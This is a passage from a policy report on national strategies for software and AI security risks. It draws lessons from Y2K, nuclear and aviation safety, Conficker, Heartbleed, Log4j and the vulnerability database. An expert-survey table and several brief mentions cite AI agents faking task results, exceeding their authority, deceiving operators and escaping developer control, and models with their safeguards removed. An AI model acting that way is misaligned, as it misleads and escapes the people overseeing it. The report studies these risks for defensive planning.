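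GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that the institute had no legal authority over the utilities. It pressed them through its grades instead. Chief executives learned each other's grades at an annual meeting, where a poor one was embarrassing, and the industry's mutual insurer took the grades into account. The institute was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, years of criticism from the institute achieved little. Change came after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been asleep in the control room, and the institute then condemned the company's management to its board.

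The institute keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak openly to inspectors. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's right to withhold the copies it receives. This secrecy makes the institute's work hard for outsiders to check. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen obtained 56 of the institute's reports and compared them with the NRC's own assessments. The group accused the NRC of failing to address problems in all eight areas the institute had examined. GAO had earlier found no evidence that the NRC substituted the institute's evaluations for its own inspections, although the NRC sometimes left it to the institute to warn the industry of a hazard.

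By about 2010 the institute cost its members around $100 million a year, or roughly $1 million per reactor. An accident, or even a long shutdown, would cost far more.

The absence of another meltdown in the United States is weaker evidence of success than it looks. If a serious accident happened once in every 5,000 years of reactor operation, a country with 100 reactors would expect one every 50 years. It would have about a 41 percent chance of none in 45 years, even if the institute had achieved nothing. Smaller events are more informative because there are more of them. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s, while plants went from producing less than 60 percent of their possible output to about 90 percent.

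Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits the nuclear industry's self-regulation with a "surprising success". The explanation, as the title suggests, is that an accident at the worst plant would threaten every owner's business. The best rival explanation is government regulation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to protest movements, tougher rules and stricter enforcement. Owners also earn more when a reactor runs without interruption, so they might have improved safety anyway.

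These explanations are hard to separate because all the pressures came at the same time and acted on the same plants. The institute's admirers do not claim that it could have worked alone. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports that Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the 2010 Gulf oil spill, considered a similar body for oil drilling and wanted it "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority". An industry body and a regulator can still both miss a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither the institute nor the NRC had noticed.

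### Aviation's reports and its joint safety team

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

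The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing anything. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Someone who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days will usually escape a fine or suspension if their record has been clean for the past five years. The system costs a few million dollars a year and has collected more than two million reports.

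Someone still had to act on safety reports, so in the late 1990s the FAA and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to decide what to fix. A White House commission had set a goal in 1997 of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80 percent in ten years. The team's members included airlines, aircraft makers and the pilots' union, and its chairs came from both government and industry.

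The team studied past accidents, estimated how many each possible remedy would have prevented, and concentrated on the remedies that would save the most lives. Suppose that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 30 percent of the risk of death, that a terrain alarm would prevent 80 percent of such crashes, and that airlines will fit it to 90 percent of their aircraft. The alarm would then cut the total risk by about 22 percent, which could be more than a remedy that prevented every accident of a rarer kind.

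Members adopted most of the remedies voluntarily and paid for the equipment and training themselves. The FAA could also write rules when it did not want to rely on voluntary action. In 2000 it required most airliners to have terrain alarms by 2005.

The team reports that the risk of death on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent in the decade to 2008. From February 2009 to January 2025, no US passenger airline crash killed more than one person.

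The team may not deserve all of the credit. Flying had been getting safer for decades before the team existed. It also began work soon after 1996, when two crashes killed 340 people, and an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by better ones regardless. Engineers had already developed the improved terrain alarm, and the FAA's rule arguably saved the lives. Still, the team gave airlines agreed spending priorities, which neither an inventor nor a list of old accidents would have provided.

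In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA's data already included more than 15,000 cases of helicopters and airliners flying close to each other there in a little over three years, 85 of them very close. Pilots and radar had supplied the warnings, but nobody with the authority to move the helicopter route had acted on them.

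### Comparing the four efforts

The four efforts had different advantages.

| Condition | Year 2000 | DNS, 2008 | Nuclear inspection | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known deadline | Yes, from the calendar | Yes, from the organisers | No | A ten-year target |
| A fix that exists | Yes | Partial | Many small ones | Many small ones |
| An identifiable owner | Yes, but millions of them | Suppliers yes, server operators less so | Yes | Yes |
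| A shared penalty for failure | Partly, through suppliers and customers | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Protection for those who report | By law | By trust | Confidential reports | By rule, through NASA |
| Someone able to compel laggards | In some industries | No | NRC | FAA |

Deadlines matter most for repairs that people can finish. *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (Government Executive, 2020) lists Koskinen's lessons for leaders who face a similar challenge "with an immutable deadline". The nuclear institute's work has no end, so it has operated without a deadline for more than 45 years. It needs steady funding and members who cannot leave.

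The power to compel seems to matter most for reaching holdouts. The DNS patch had skilled organisers, free software and wide publicity, yet a quarter of Faber's servers remained vulnerable. The FAA's rule reached airlines that would not have bought the alarm on their own. But four successes cannot show which conditions are essential, since some failed efforts may have met the same conditions.

### Which conditions does AI risk meet?

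*Y2K successful practice for AI alignment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, expresses the hope that efforts to prevent dangerous AI will succeed as the Y2K effort did. It points to early warnings, tests that showed the danger, and pressure from above. AI risk has plenty of warnings but no test as good as setting a computer's clock forward, because a model that resists every attack in testing may still fail against one that nobody tried.

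AI risk also has no known deadline, because nobody can say when attackers will find a given vulnerability or when a model will become capable of something new and dangerous. Developers can set deadlines for individual flaws, as Anthropic does, but these are weaker than the Y2K deadline. A company that ignored Y2K faced its own failure on 1 January 2000, whereas most of the risk falls on the software's users when a volunteer maintainer misses Anthropic's date.

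Software vulnerabilities usually meet the second condition, but model flaws mostly do not. The DNS patch is encouraging because it made attacks thousands of times harder even though it left the flaw in place. That margin was reliable because it depended on how many random values an attacker had to guess. Defences against hidden instructions have no such guarantee, and a new form of attack can undo them. Aviation's method of adding many partial safeguards and measuring which ones save lives suits model flaws better.

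The country has 94 reactors at 55 plants (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026), and the NRC can name everyone responsible for them. A handful of companies make the most capable closed models, so they could form an inspection body about as easily as the utilities did. But nobody has a similar list of who runs copies of open-weight models, or of which products contain a particular free library. An AI version of the nuclear institute could therefore cover the leading developers well but leave out many of the places where the damage would occur.

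AI developers would only partly share the penalty for one company's failure. A disaster with one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for utilities. But in 1979 most utilities were local monopolies that lost nothing by helping each other, while AI companies compete for the same customers and might gain from a rival's embarrassment. Airlines also compete, yet they cooperate on safety because a crash frightens passengers away from flying in general. It is not yet clear that a hospital would similarly give up AI because a different company's product had failed elsewhere.

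Protection for people who report flaws is easier to provide. The safe harbours that CISA recommends are voluntary, and many of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no channel for reports. The Y2K disclosure law is a good precedent for protecting companies that want to warn competitors, as is NASA's role for protecting employees, who may be more willing to trust a body that cannot punish them. The same idea could apply to near misses involving AI.

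Only some laggards can be compelled to act. Regulators of banks, hospitals and power companies can set rules for the organisations they supervise, and auditors and insurers could apply pressure as they did before 2000, but none of them can order an unpaid maintainer to write a patch. Organisations also differ in what they can afford. Utilities and airlines could pay for safety and pass much of the cost on to their customers, but a rural hospital may be late because it has only two technicians, and a fine would leave it with less money to hire a third.

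## Which past efforts fell short, and why?

Most efforts that fell short could not sustain routine work for years or could not get fixes to the people who needed them. A US programme for sharing threat data lost about two-thirds of its participants in four years. Volunteers cut the Conficker worm off from its makers, but millions of computers stayed infected. Companies promised money for open-source software after the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, and less than eight years later the Log4Shell flaw turned up in a different open-source library. In 2024 the National Vulnerability Database almost stopped processing new flaws because a contract had expired.

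### Automatic sharing of threat data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share details of cyber threats with the government or one another. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service launched in 2016 and run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), passes such details between computers in real time. For example, if a bank reported the internet address of an attacker probing its network, a hospital's firewall could block that address within minutes.

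Participation peaked in 2020, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

A few contributors caused most of the swings in volume. SC Media reported that volume fell between 2020 and 2022 mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns. One cybersecurity company accounted for most of the recovery in 2024, supplying 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal one. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million. Because the company contributed more than 4 million indicators to each collection, the official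 total also probably counts many of them twice.

The same legal protection applied while participation rose and while it fell, so fear of lawsuits can't explain why participants left. The inspector general blames CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep members. That is probably part of the reason, but CISA officials described problems that more recruiting would not solve. Participants had trouble picking out the indicators that mattered to their sector, many security products did not properly support the data format, and some agencies did not want to spend staff time preparing data for others.

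The service may also not have been very useful. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* describes an earlier review, which found that the information shared in 2019 and 2020, the programme's most popular years, was often not good enough to identify and stop threats. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten answered, none of them federal agencies. Those ten found the service useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

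Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That would be good value if it prevented one serious hospital shutdown a year, but nobody can say whether it does, because the inspector general counted participants and indicators rather than attacks prevented.

An experiment with hacked websites gives better evidence on whether sharing information reduces harm. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) sent some site owners or hosts a detailed report of the infection, others a brief one, and the rest nothing. After 16 days, 62 percent of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 45 percent of those with none. The brief reports worked about as well as sending nothing. A bare internet address in a feed of millions is more like the brief report, although it warns of a possible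 attack rather than a successful one.

The decline of AIS does not show that the law failed, because the law also protects companies that share information privately. Banks and utilities want Congress to extend it to 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported. They have had to make do with short extensions:

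| Date | What happened to the law |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | It expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | The president signed a renewal to 30 September, backdated to the first expiry |
| September 2026 | A stopgap moved the expiry to 11 December |
| 8 December 2026 | House members proposed an extension to 19 March 2027 |

The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse and reconsider how they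 share information. Companies that have to do this every few months have a reason to share less, even if Congress renews the law each time.

### The Conficker worm

Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 23 October 2008. Four weeks later, somebody released Conficker, a program that used the flaw to spread between computers. About 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

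Infected computers formed a botnet, a network of remotely controlled machines. Every day, each machine generated the same list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's makers only had to register one of those addresses to take control. Researchers worked out how the list was generated, and a volunteer group from Microsoft, antivirus companies, universities and internet registries began to register or block the addresses before the worm's makers could use them.

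*Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's review for the Department of Homeland Security, judged the working group very successful at blocking the addresses that the Conficker worm generated. When a new version began generating 50,000 addresses a day, the working group had less than three weeks to organise cooperation from more than 100 countries, and it still blocked most of the addresses.

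In March 2009 the group failed to register three addresses, and the worm's makers used the gap to update nearly a million computers. Such a mistake was almost inevitable. Even if the group blocked each address with 99.99 percent reliability, at 250 addresses a day it would have an 89 percent chance of missing at least one in 90 days. In April the makers used part of the botnet to sell fake antivirus software, and close to a million people bought it. The makers have apparently not updated the worm since.

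Cleaning the infected computers went much worse. At least five million were still infected at the time of the review, and members of the group called this work an "absolute failure". Some thought it had never been a realistic goal. Blocking addresses required help from registries, which the group could contact, but cleaning required action by millions of people who mostly did not know their computers were infected. Internet providers could identify those customers, but the group approached providers through personal contacts and had no systematic way to reach them all. It also had no power over its own volunteers, who could quit. Members recommended hiring two or three permanent staff, who might have caught the missed addresses but could hardly have cleaned millions of computers.

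Several countries set up national centres to collect data on infected machines and pass it to internet providers, which were supposed to notify their customers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the Conficker worm in 62 countries for almost six years to test whether the centres worked. The number of infected machines fell by about 37 percent a year in the typical country. At that rate, clearing nine-tenths of them takes five years, and nearly a million were still infected at the end of the study.

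Countries with national centres cleaned up Conficker no faster than other countries. If the centres had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 54 percent of the time. Asghari and colleagues found that most infections were on the networks of ordinary internet providers, which rules out the explanation that they were in company or university networks beyond the centres' reach. Providers may instead have ignored Conficker because its makers had lost control of it. That would have been a mistake, since about 15 percent of the internet addresses with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous infection, also had Conficker.

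The study could have missed a moderate benefit from national centres because only a handful of countries had one. In addition, Germany's centre opened in 2010, after much of the country's work on Conficker was done. Finland's programme seems to have helped, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, but Norway and Sweden kept infections low without one.

By 2012 Conficker was spreading mainly through weak or stolen passwords, according to a Microsoft report that Dark Reading (2012) covered, so even a patched computer could catch it. Two North American internet providers told Asghari's team that some customers were infected again soon after a clean-up. Other customers ignored repeated notices. In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, which suggests that its victims were also slower than most people to replace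 their computers.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the promised money

Microsoft had the money to maintain Windows, but OpenSSL, a free encryption library that protected a large share of the web, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations before researchers announced the Heartbleed flaw in April 2014. OpenSSL let one computer check that a connection was still working by asking the other to repeat a short message, but it did not verify the message's stated length. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that letter in the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

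In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular secure websites were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed. About 3 percent were still vulnerable almost two months later, so most website operators acted quickly. But only a tenth of the vulnerable sites replaced their security certificates in the first month, and anyone who had stolen a site's key could keep using it until the site replaced its certificate.

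The team also tested whether a direct warning helps. Three weeks after the announcement, it emailed some operators of servers that were still vulnerable and delayed emailing the others. Over the next week or so, about 40 percent of the first group installed the patch, compared with 27 percent of the second. The warnings therefore led to about one extra patch for every eight operators emailed, which is a good result for so little effort, but most of the warned operators still did not install the patch in that time.

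The publicity led Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies to join the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a Linux Foundation fund. Each promised $100,000 a year for three years, or nearly $4 million between them. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, but not for work on Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events.

In December 2021 the public learned that the logging software Log4j could treat text it was recording as an instruction to fetch and run code from elsewhere. An attacker could take over a server by typing one line into a login box or a game's chat window. Log4j's volunteers had a fix ready within about two weeks of the first report, but had to release three more versions that month as people found further flaws.

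Finding every copy of Log4j was the harder job. Google found that more than 80 percent of the affected Java packages used Log4j only indirectly, through another component. A hospital might have to wait for a fix from a supplier that was waiting for its own supplier. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and company experts, reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, and that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, so the emergency response may have worked better than its reputation suggests. But companies did not have to report such attacks, so the board could have missed some.

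In May 2022 the Linux Foundation and its partners presented a two-year plan, costing about $150 million, to secure free software. Companies initially pledged $30 million, and nobody seems to have published a full account of how much of the rest they paid. In March 2024 an engineer discovered, largely by luck, that somebody had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. One overworked volunteer had maintained the tool, and the attacker had spent about two years gaining the volunteer's trust by offering to help.

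More money would not necessarily have prevented these flaws. A second OpenSSL developer reviewed the code that caused Heartbleed and missed the mistake. But paid researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, later found it independently, so paying people to look for flaws seems to work.

In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris argues that voluntary funding is not enough. Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, wants governments to pay maintainers, consider making commercial vendors liable for flaws, and require companies that sell closed software to spend part of their profits on the free libraries they use. Compulsory payments would be more reliable than pledges made after each disaster, but someone would still have to guess which of thousands of libraries will have the next flaw as serious as Log4j's.

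### The National Vulnerability Database

A CVE number identifies a flaw, but a hospital can't tell from the number alone whether it owns the affected product. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards body NIST has run since 2005, adds the affected products and a severity score to each CVE record. Many scanners that check networks for known flaws depend on this step, which is called enrichment.

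Until 2024 the analysts generally kept up. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) explains how a contract problem stopped them. NIST relied on one contractor for enrichment, under a contract reserved for small businesses. A larger company bought the contractor in 2021, which made the contractor ineligible to compete for the renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but did not have a new contract in place when the old one lapsed in February 2024. The new contract began in May, and its analysts were not fully trained until November.

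The database lost funding at the same time. CISA had provided nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half the database's budget, but nothing the following year. The NIST manager in charge did not want to ask for more because other projects also needed funds. NIST's leaders found the money only after enrichment had been at a near standstill for over a month.

NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, but it had no realistic chance of doing so. About 13,000 flaws were unprocessed at the start of June and new ones kept arriving, so its analysts would have had to process about 6,200 a month. They had never processed more than 5,000. The inspector general estimated that they could have processed about 5,300 even if every analyst had been trained and working only on enrichment. By the end of 2025, the backlog exceeded 27,000.

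NIST (2026) puts more weight on the number of new flaws, which rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. This growth cannot explain why the backlog began suddenly in February 2024, but it helps explain why it has lasted. The analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, a record, and the inspector general expects more than 60,000 new ones in 2026. At the 2025 pace, the analysts would fall behind by about 18,000 a year even if they started with no backlog.

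Poor coordination between CISA and NIST wasted some of their capacity. In May 2024 CISA began its own enrichment programme, which did most of the same work as NIST's and used the same contractor. CISA invited NIST to announce it jointly, but NIST did not take part. For months NIST would not use CISA's results because its system could not show that they came from CISA. The inspector general found at least 21,000 cases of duplicated work, which cost about $200,000. The lost time probably mattered more than this small sum.

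NIST argued that its own severity scores protect users from suppliers who understate their flaws. The inspector general saw no evidence that suppliers do this and doubted that NIST's scores were reliable. Three of its specialists scored 69 flaws, with two of them independently assessing each one, and the two agreed completely on only eight. Complete agreement is a strict test, though, because two people can disagree about a detail and still agree that a flaw is severe.

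In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and those in critical software, among others, and has set aside most of the old backlog. NIST says it has always put exploited flaws first. The inspector general found that 34 percent of the 226 exploited flaws it examined took longer than one weekday to enrich after CISA listed them. That finding does not disprove NIST's claim, because the one-weekday limit was the inspector general's own standard, not a rule that NIST had broken.

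NIST's new policy is sensible for most users but could hurt those with unusual equipment. Suppose a flaw affects a pump controller that only a few hundred hospitals use. If NIST gives the flaw its lowest priority, a hospital's scanner may never connect the CVE number to the pumps. The hospital can email NIST to ask for enrichment, but its technicians would first have to learn about the flaw some other way.

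The CVE programme faced a similar threat in April 2025, when MITRE, which runs it, warned that its federal contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last minute, The Record (2025) reported. In January 2026 the programme's board heard that there would be no new funding gap in March. The programme never stopped, but companies and governments worldwide had learned that their shared system for numbering vulnerabilities depended on one US agency's contract.

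In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database. Its questions include whether the present identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough now that AI finds so many flaws (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). Replies were due by 13 October. In their reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue that AI has overtaken traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and call for four structural changes to the whole CVE system. Karthik Swarnam of the security company ArmorCode told the press that the database should help defenders decide which flaws to fix first (Mitchell, *NIST seeks input to modernise vulnerability database*, 2026). Better automation would speed up the analysts' slowest task, matching flaws to products, but it would not have helped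 in February 2024, when there was no contract to pay the analysts.

### What the failures change about the six conditions

These cases suggest that several of the conditions behind the successful efforts are weaker on their own. Conficker spread even though a fix existed before the worm did. Many companies left AIS despite having legal protection while using it. NIST was clearly responsible for the NVD and had a public deadline, but it lacked the staff to meet the deadline and faced no obvious penalty for missing it.

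The lack of power to compel is a better explanation for why these efforts fell short. The Conficker group could not order an internet provider to contact its customers, and nobody could order the companies that used OpenSSL or Log4j to help pay for them. Compulsion would also have had limits, since customers could still ignore a notice that the law required their provider to send.

Steady funding is a seventh condition. Nuclear operators have paid for their inspection body for more than 45 years, whereas the NVD lost half its budget when one agency chose not to renew an agreement. Steady funding matters most for services that other organisations build into their own tools, because a gap of a few months can leave a backlog that lasts for years. Funding also has to grow with the work, since a budget that was adequate for the number of flaws in 2020 would be far too small now.

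The other addition is a way to reach the last user, with a warning specific enough to act on and help for those who can't act alone. In the experiments with hacked websites and Heartbleed, good warnings sped up repairs, but many recipients had still done nothing when the researchers checked. A coordinator warning a rural hospital should therefore name the affected pump, explain the fix and then call to ask whether anyone has installed it.

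## What would a national strategy contain, and who would do each part?

A national strategy would need to cover seven jobs, from measuring the country's exposure to keeping services running when defences fail. Governments could start several of these quickly and cheaply, because they mostly involve collecting and sharing information. Installing fixes costs far more, and it is where earlier efforts most often fell short.

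| Job | Who knows most | Who has authority | Who would pay | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess national exposure | Operators of essential services, security agencies | Central government | Taxpayers | Money goes to the most visible risks instead of the largest |
| Test models before release | AI developers, a few outside testers | Developers, unless the law gives government a say | Developers, and taxpayers for government testers | The country learns what a model can do when somebody misuses it |
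| Report dangerous capabilities | Developers' staff, outside testers | Developers, unless the law requires reports | Taxpayers | Defenders find out no earlier than attackers |
| Set minimum security standards | Engineers, standards bodies | Regulators, large buyers | Regulated firms and their customers | One careless firm exposes the others |
| Find and rank flaws | AI developers, software companies, researchers | Each owner, over its own code | Developers, software companies, taxpayers | Technicians fix the wrong flaws first |
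| Pay for and install fixes | Maintainers, operators' technicians | Each operator, over its own systems | Operators that can afford it; taxpayers or large customers for the rest | Patches exist, but the pumps stay exposed |
| Keep services running | Operators, local emergency managers | Operators, and governments in an emergency | Operators, insurers, taxpayers | One failed system closes a hospital |

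Different groups often hold the knowledge, authority and money that a strategy needs. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts held AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing them, and considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable. Such a split is common in safety work, as when airline passengers rely on others to inspect the engines. But it means that the people who could prevent the harm will not suffer most of it, so a strategy has to give them another reason to act.

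Naming an owner for each job also matters, as the OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* found in a comparison of four countries. Ireland gives each risk to a lead department but has no standard procedure for new risks that involve several departments, so some of these may have no owner. A US official told the OECD that leaders are reluctant to accept new duties without the resources to carry them out. A strategy that names a lead agency but gives it no budget will probably meet the same reluctance.

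### Measuring a country's exposure

A hospital can measure its exposure window in days, but nobody can add up the windows of every organisation in a country. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose using indirect indicators instead, as researchers already do for natural disasters. They sort the indicators into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
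- Coping capacity is the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. For cyberattacks, it includes how quickly organisations install patches and how many security professionals the country has.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training programmes and security standards for infrastructure.

The framework also covers chemical and biological attacks, with indicators such as medical stockpiles and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A developer could use the results to set stricter safeguards in countries with weak defences, and a government could use them to decide where to spend.

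Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data, much of it out of date. They found gaps in the supply of cybersecurity workers and in government agencies' compliance with core security requirements. They did not score the country because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough and they had no comparable results for other countries. They also left out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human authority, because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to measure a society's readiness for it.

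Some of the suggested indicators could mislead. The number of GitHub users is a poor proxy for the number of security professionals, since most programmers do not specialise in security. The number of recorded cyberattacks may rise because a country has become better at detecting them.

An overall score could also mislead. Suppose one country scores 90 for tracking incidents, 90 for its workforce and 30 for patching, while another scores 65 for each. The first has the higher average, 70 against 65, but it may be easier to attack because so many of its computers are unpatched. Publishing the separate indicators would avoid this problem and help the government see what to fix.

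### What 64 experts thought of Australia's risks

A government can also ask experts which threats deserve attention. In 2025, the Australian charity Good Ancestors used the method of Britain's national risk assessment to survey 64 specialists in fields such as AI, cybersecurity and law. The specialists judged how likely each of five threats was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be (Good Ancestors, *Horizon 2*, 2025).

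| Threat | Moderate harm or worse is likely | Harm would be significant or worse | Current measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents do a task badly or fake the result | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| AI agents exceed their authority | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| People misuse open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| AI gives people dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Developers lose control of an AI system | 18% | 74% | 93% |

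"Likely" meant a chance of at least 55 percent. Moderate harm started at nine deaths or A$20 million in losses, and significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million. More than half the experts thought a loss of control would be catastrophic, with over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses.

The experts' top priority was AI that gives people dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon. They put the chance of at least moderate harm at 40 to 50 percent, according to The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article by the study's researchers. They put the chance of loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, a risk the article calls comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence.

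That comparison makes the two estimates look more alike than they are. Pandemics have happened many times, so we can check estimates of their likelihood against history, but nobody has seen an AI system cause a national catastrophe by escaping control. Good Ancestors also campaigns for an Australian AI law, and people who already worried about these risks may have been more willing to take part.

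The wider survey by Saeri and colleagues has a similar difficulty. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe within five years if organisations took no extra precautions. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, about what the United States spent preparing its computers for the year 2000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may not be equivalent.

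Expert surveys are more useful for finding threats that nobody is handling. Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and in aircraft, but The Strategist could find nobody responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. A government can act on that finding even if the experts' probabilities are wrong.

### Testing models and reporting what they can do

Only the developer knows much about a model before its release, so a government that wants to test it early needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. Early testing matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Good Ancestors cites research from July 2025 in which such models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, but with about 95 percent once researchers had removed the safeguards. Testers therefore need to examine open-weight models both with and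 without safeguards.

The results also have to reach people who can use them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system modelled on coordinated disclosure for software flaws. A dual-use capability is one that can do serious harm but may also help defenders, such as the ability to find exploitable flaws in many programs. Developers, outside testers and independent researchers would report these capabilities to a coordinator, preferably in government. The coordinator would check and rank the reports, then send the important ones to organisations that could prepare a defence.

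Reporting a capability differs from reporting a software flaw because a patch cannot remove the danger. A developer can restrict its own model, but another company will probably build one with the same ability. Early disclosure is meant to give defenders time to protect the likely targets. If a model could design dangerous pathogens, for example, companies that make synthetic DNA could improve their screening before similar models became widely available.

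O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and identified four gaps in the arrangements of 2024:

- Evaluation: Researchers did not agree on which capabilities were dangerous, and a test for one company's model might not work on another's.
- Reporting: Companies feared leaks and bad publicity, and many employees had signed non-disclosure agreements. A tester who got a model to work out classified nuclear information might even have broken the law.
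- Coordination: No federal office had both the job and the resources. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, sent some test results to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, but it relied on a legal power that the government had mainly used for surveys of the defence industry.
- Defence: CISA was the obvious agency for cyberattacks and the health department for biological threats, but nobody was clearly responsible for a model that deceived its operators.

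The proposal would do the most to improve reporting and coordination. It would give people who find vulnerabilities a standard form, legal protection and one place to send reports, and it would assign a lead agency to each type of threat. The coordinator would be responsible for any risk not assigned to anyone else. Developers could still contact agencies directly, which partly addresses the Internet Governance Project's concern that a central clearinghouse would cause delay.

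They suggest four bodies that could house the coordinator: the export control bureau, CISA, the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CISA has the most experience working with private defenders. CAISI is part of NIST, which is not a regulator, so companies might report to it more openly, as pilots did to NASA. Whichever body is chosen will hold a list of dangerous AI capabilities, and foreign spies would want to steal that list.

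O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need about 15 people and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That range is plausible for reports about capabilities, since ten companies testing for five capabilities every quarter would produce 200 reports a year. But an office that size could not also handle software flaws, as Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 to open-source maintainers by November 2026. A country would need a separate and much larger clearinghouse for those.

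To show how the system might work, O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer whose unreleased model becomes much better at finding and exploiting flaws. The developer tells the coordinator, and federal agencies use the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure for operators to patch. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos began in much the same way, but seven months later most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched. The imagined year of warning would help only if people could install fixes much faster.

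### How can a government get others to cooperate?

A government has five main ways to get companies and other organisations to do their share.

| Tool | Speed | Coverage | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Weeks or months | Organisations that want to join | Members may leave when cooperation becomes costly |
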